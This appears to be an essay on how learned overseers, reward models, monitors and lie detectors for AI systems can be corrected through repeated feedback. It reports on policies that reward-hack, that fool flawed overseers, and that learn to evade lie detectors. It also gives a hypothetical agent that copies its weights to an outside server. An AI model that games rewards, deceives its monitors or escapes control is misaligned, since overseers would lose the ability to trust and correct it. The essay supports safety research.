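These limits on the number of mistakes assume that someone checks every output. If people check a random 1% of outputs, they catch about 1% of the mistakes, so a learner that needs 20 corrections may make about 2,000 mistakes before it has received them all. Delay has a similar effect. If each correct verdict arrives 100 rounds late, developers can run 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its verdict before its next turn. Each copy may then make 20 mistakes, for a total of up to 2,000.

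People also disagree, so no rule will match every label. The learner can then only try to limit how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule in the family. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) cites a proof that no method can guarantee fewer than √(LT/8) extra mistakes over T rounds, where L is the Littlestone dimension. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) gives a matching upper limit on the order of √(LT), ignoring logarithms. With L = 20 and a million rounds, the two formulas give about 1,600 and 4,500. Extra mistakes keep accumulating, but they make up a shrinking share of all verdicts.

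Limiting the policy's movement makes the opponent weaker. Suppose no input can become more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed starting distribution, as with best-of-n, where 1/σ is n. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a limit on extra mistakes for this case, which I state without constants:

√(T · VC · log(T/σ))

VC is the VC dimension, which is 1 for the dose cutoff even at unlimited precision. Over a million rounds against best-of-16, the formula gives about 4,100 extra mistakes, while an unrestricted opponent could force half a million. If developers limit the KL divergence instead, the best bound in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling with Applications to Smoothed* (2023) grows with T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds. So the dose cutoff can be learned by correction even under a KL limit, although such a limit gives weak protection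 against any one rare error.

### Repairing a reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proves a guarantee for a correction loop that starts with a human-written reward. In the paper's traffic simulation, that reward is the cars' average speed. A policy trained on it makes self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the highway down.

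In each round, their method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then fits a correction and adds it to the written reward. The correction is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already agrees with a comparison. Where they disagree, the method favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one.

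Total regret over T rounds is guaranteed to grow no faster than √T, ignoring logarithms. With four times as many rounds, the bound on total regret therefore doubles, and the bound on average regret per round halves. The proof requires that the true value of a run is a weighted sum of known features, with known limits on the features and weights, and that people choose between runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The method must also explore, sometimes taking the policies that could still be the best and comparing the two whose difference is most uncertain.

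The limit also includes a factor that grows with how lopsided people's choices can get. This factor is about 150 if scores can differ by up to five points and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to ten. When one run is far better, people choose it nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better it is. For language, the first condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum gives the quality of an answer.

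The experiments used a version without the extra exploration, and the √T guarantee doesn't cover that version. A second theorem does, and it shows that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This theorem assumes error-free comparisons between all the runs that either policy might produce, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

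The method matched or beat every alternative on four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. The repaired policies also outperformed the reference policy on all four. But a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, so they contained no human misjudgments. On the insulin task, a policy trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training ran longer than it had during the repair process. That fits Greenblatt's account, in which a reward has to be right only until the next labels arrive.

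### Finding errors before the policy does

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors in advance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a method from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech that trains a policy to write answers that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. In tests on three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the model. Ordinary overoptimization produced such failures 18% to 24% of the time.

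The researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer, marked the ordinary answer as better, and retrained the reward model with about 1,000 of these pairs. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies then kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. If exploits used to appear every 200 steps, developers might now have 400 to 600 steps before they needed new labels. The method took about three times the computation, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

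Nobody had to label the added pairs, because the method assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. This worked for the attacks, where disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, but for ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05. The method also misses errors that both models share. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.

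The reward model's score on a standard accuracy test rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the test would hardly have revealed the improvement. The original attack's failure after two rounds is also limited evidence of robustness, because defended Go programs stopped the attacks they had trained on and then lost to new ones.

### A million actions

The guarantees so far allow some mistakes, which is acceptable only if no single mistake matters much. Paul Christiano's low-stakes setting, where only long-run average behaviour matters, meets this condition. *Low stakes alignment* adds that the AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

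To argue that average behaviour is then enough, Christiano adds up the losses from each decision. A decision's loss is how much worse the system's output is than an aligned system's would be, assuming that an aligned system makes every later decision. Each loss is small if people can repair the effects of a bad decision, and retraining limits the number of bad decisions. But if one decision can ruin everything that follows, its loss alone can be as large as everything at stake.

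Suppose a monitor lets through one harmful action for every 10,000 actions a system takes. Over a million actions, about 100 harmful ones get through. If they are wrongly approved refunds of $50 each, the company loses about $5,000, and its staff can reverse the refunds and retrain the monitor. But if even one of the 100 can't be undone, such as an AI agent copying its own weights to a server outside the company's control, repeated correction has failed. Even if each miss had a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible miss would be about 63%.

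To have a 99% chance of no misses in a million actions, developers would need a miss rate of about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million random tests without an error. The requirement is looser if dangerous attempts are rare. If the system makes only ten, a monitor that misses one attempt in a thousand gives the same 99% chance, as long as its misses are independent. But a system that has learned what the monitor overlooks won't choose its attempts at random.

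A small mistake bound isn't enough when a single mistake can be catastrophic. In the table above, an overseer that has to find the one bad output among a million needs only one correction, because it can approve everything until it is corrected for approving the bad output. If that output causes a catastrophe, the correction comes too late. An overseer that must never approve the bad output has to reject every output that a person hasn't yet cleared, which could mean 999,999 false alarms.

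*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies this trade-off for learned verifiers that check a model's reasoning step by step. For any number of wrong approvals developers allow, a variant of the Littlestone dimension gives the lowest limit on total mistakes that a learner can guarantee. In the example, allowing one wrong approval instead of none reduces that limit from 999,999 to one.

Asking for help can replace some of the false alarms. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. It proves that in general a learner must either keep asking a mentor forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, the learner can get closer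 and closer to the mentor's level of safety while asking less and less often.

Asking a mentor for help works only if the learner recognizes unfamiliar situations before it acts in them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. An exploit that closely resembles a harmless output would break that assumption.

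### What each job requires

| Job | What the overseer must get right | Can people correct a mistake in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Average scores on what the current policy writes, until the next labels arrive | Usually, if people can judge the outputs and the policy can do no lasting harm during training |
| Runtime filter, low stakes | Enough verdicts to keep the total harm affordable | Yes, by undoing the action and retraining the filter |
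| Runtime filter, high stakes | Every dangerous attempt | No. Corrections have to come from tests before use |
| One-off audit | A single verdict on a finished system | Only if developers can withdraw the system before it does lasting harm |

Providing a training signal is the easiest job for a learned overseer, because developers can undo an exploit by returning to an earlier checkpoint. But the policy makes many attempts, and training reinforces any rewarded error it reaches.

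Runtime filters in low-stakes settings can also learn from their mistakes, but false alarms cost money too. For a filter that guards against a catastrophe, developers can use repeated correction before deployment by staging attacks in a test environment where a miss does no harm. They then depend on real attempts resembling the staged ones. A mistake bound can't guarantee that they will, because it limits how many mistakes the filter makes but not when it makes them, so the last one may come after deployment.

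Online learning does little to help an audit, because an audit has only one chance to get the decision right. Developers weaken an audit if they resubmit until they pass. If an audit wrongly passes 5% of bad systems and its errors are independent, developers who submit up to ten bad versions will get at least one through about 40% of the time.

### Corrections from people who are wrong

A mistake bound counts disagreements with the labels, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose the highest safe dose is 40 mg, but everyone who labels the data believes it is 50 mg. The overseer learns the 50 mg cutoff after at most six corrections. It then approves an unsafe 45 mg dose every time, and nobody corrects it. It would still count as very sample-efficient by the measure in Greenblatt and Gleave's dispute.

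Collecting more opinions reduces random errors but makes shared ones worse. If eleven people are each right 73% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 95% of the time. By the same calculation, a persuasive falsehood that fools each person 73% of the time fools the majority about 95% of the time.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tested several kinds of flawed overseer in a version of the word game CodeNames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. A small language model gives a one-word clue, and a program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed before that. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, a negligent one ignores two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to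 the clue.

The overseer could judge clues alone or with help. In the consultancy protocol, the model lists the words it is aiming for, so the overseer doesn't have to look for them. In the critiques protocol, a second model also points out bad words that might spoil the clue. Some runs also rewarded the model for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would, to give it an incentive to fool the overseer.

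| Protocol | Overseer | True score | True score with incentive | Verdicts correct | Verdicts correct with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% | 100% |
| Unaided | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% | 25% |
| Unaided | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% | 22% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% | 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 71% | 65% |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% | 91% |
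| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% | 65% |

Consultancy compensated for laziness, and critiques compensated for both laziness and negligence. Neither removed the effect of bias, because the overseer still made the final comparison with the same distorted sense of similarity. The unaided biased overseer estimated the score at 4.26 when it was 2.69, and with the incentive it estimated 3.94 when the true score was 1.46. With further training but no incentive, the true score levelled off while the overseer's score kept rising. With the incentive, the true score eventually fell.

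Assistance did reduce the work, from about nine comparisons per clue to between two and five. But as a commenter on the study pointed out, the game makes critiques look better than they would on other tasks. The strongest objection to a clue is always the bad word that really would end the round, so a critic can't win with a convincing but false objection, whereas a critic of a legal argument or a research plan can.

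A lie detector might supply the correction that people can't. In FAR.AI's experiments, the cheap labeller, which handles every response the detector doesn't flag, prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The first study, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found very different outcomes depending on the detector and the training method:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Deceptive answers from the trained policy |
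|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. These policies nearly always evaded the detector used in training. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The methods probably differ because GRPO lets a policy try its own answers and rewards the ones that evade the detector, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answers.

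The rewards in the study show how much this selection matters. An undetected lie earns 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If a detector catches 70% of lies, a lie chosen at random earns −0.1 points on average, so honesty should score higher. GRPO policies lied anyway, because they had learned which kinds of lies the detector misses. A strong KL penalty could prevent this. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of undetected lies was about 90% under a weak penalty, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

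In their June 2026 scaling study, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept every policy to about 0.15 nats, so the study doesn't cover heavy optimization. Its figures for undetected deception also depend on the detector threshold. To compare all the policies, they used one fixed threshold, which caught only about 80% of lies in the first study. Some of the 14% undetected deception in the largest model may therefore be lies that the stricter detector used in training would have flagged.

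Larger reward models were no less likely to reward undetected lies. The improvement with scale seems to come partly from larger policies being more honest before reinforcement learning began. The trend was clear only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

The method needs few reliable labels. In the first study, the detector learned from about 3,250 examples, 5% of a dataset of 65,000. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes every flagged response and uses no reliable labeller after the detector is trained. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, both versions left roughly 10% to 20% of answers deceptive and undetected.

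Somebody still has to know which of the first few thousand answers are lies. In these experiments that was easy, because each lie contradicted a fact stated in the prompt. For claims that no person can check, developers would have to train the detector on lies about simpler matters and hope it also detects lies about the harder ones.
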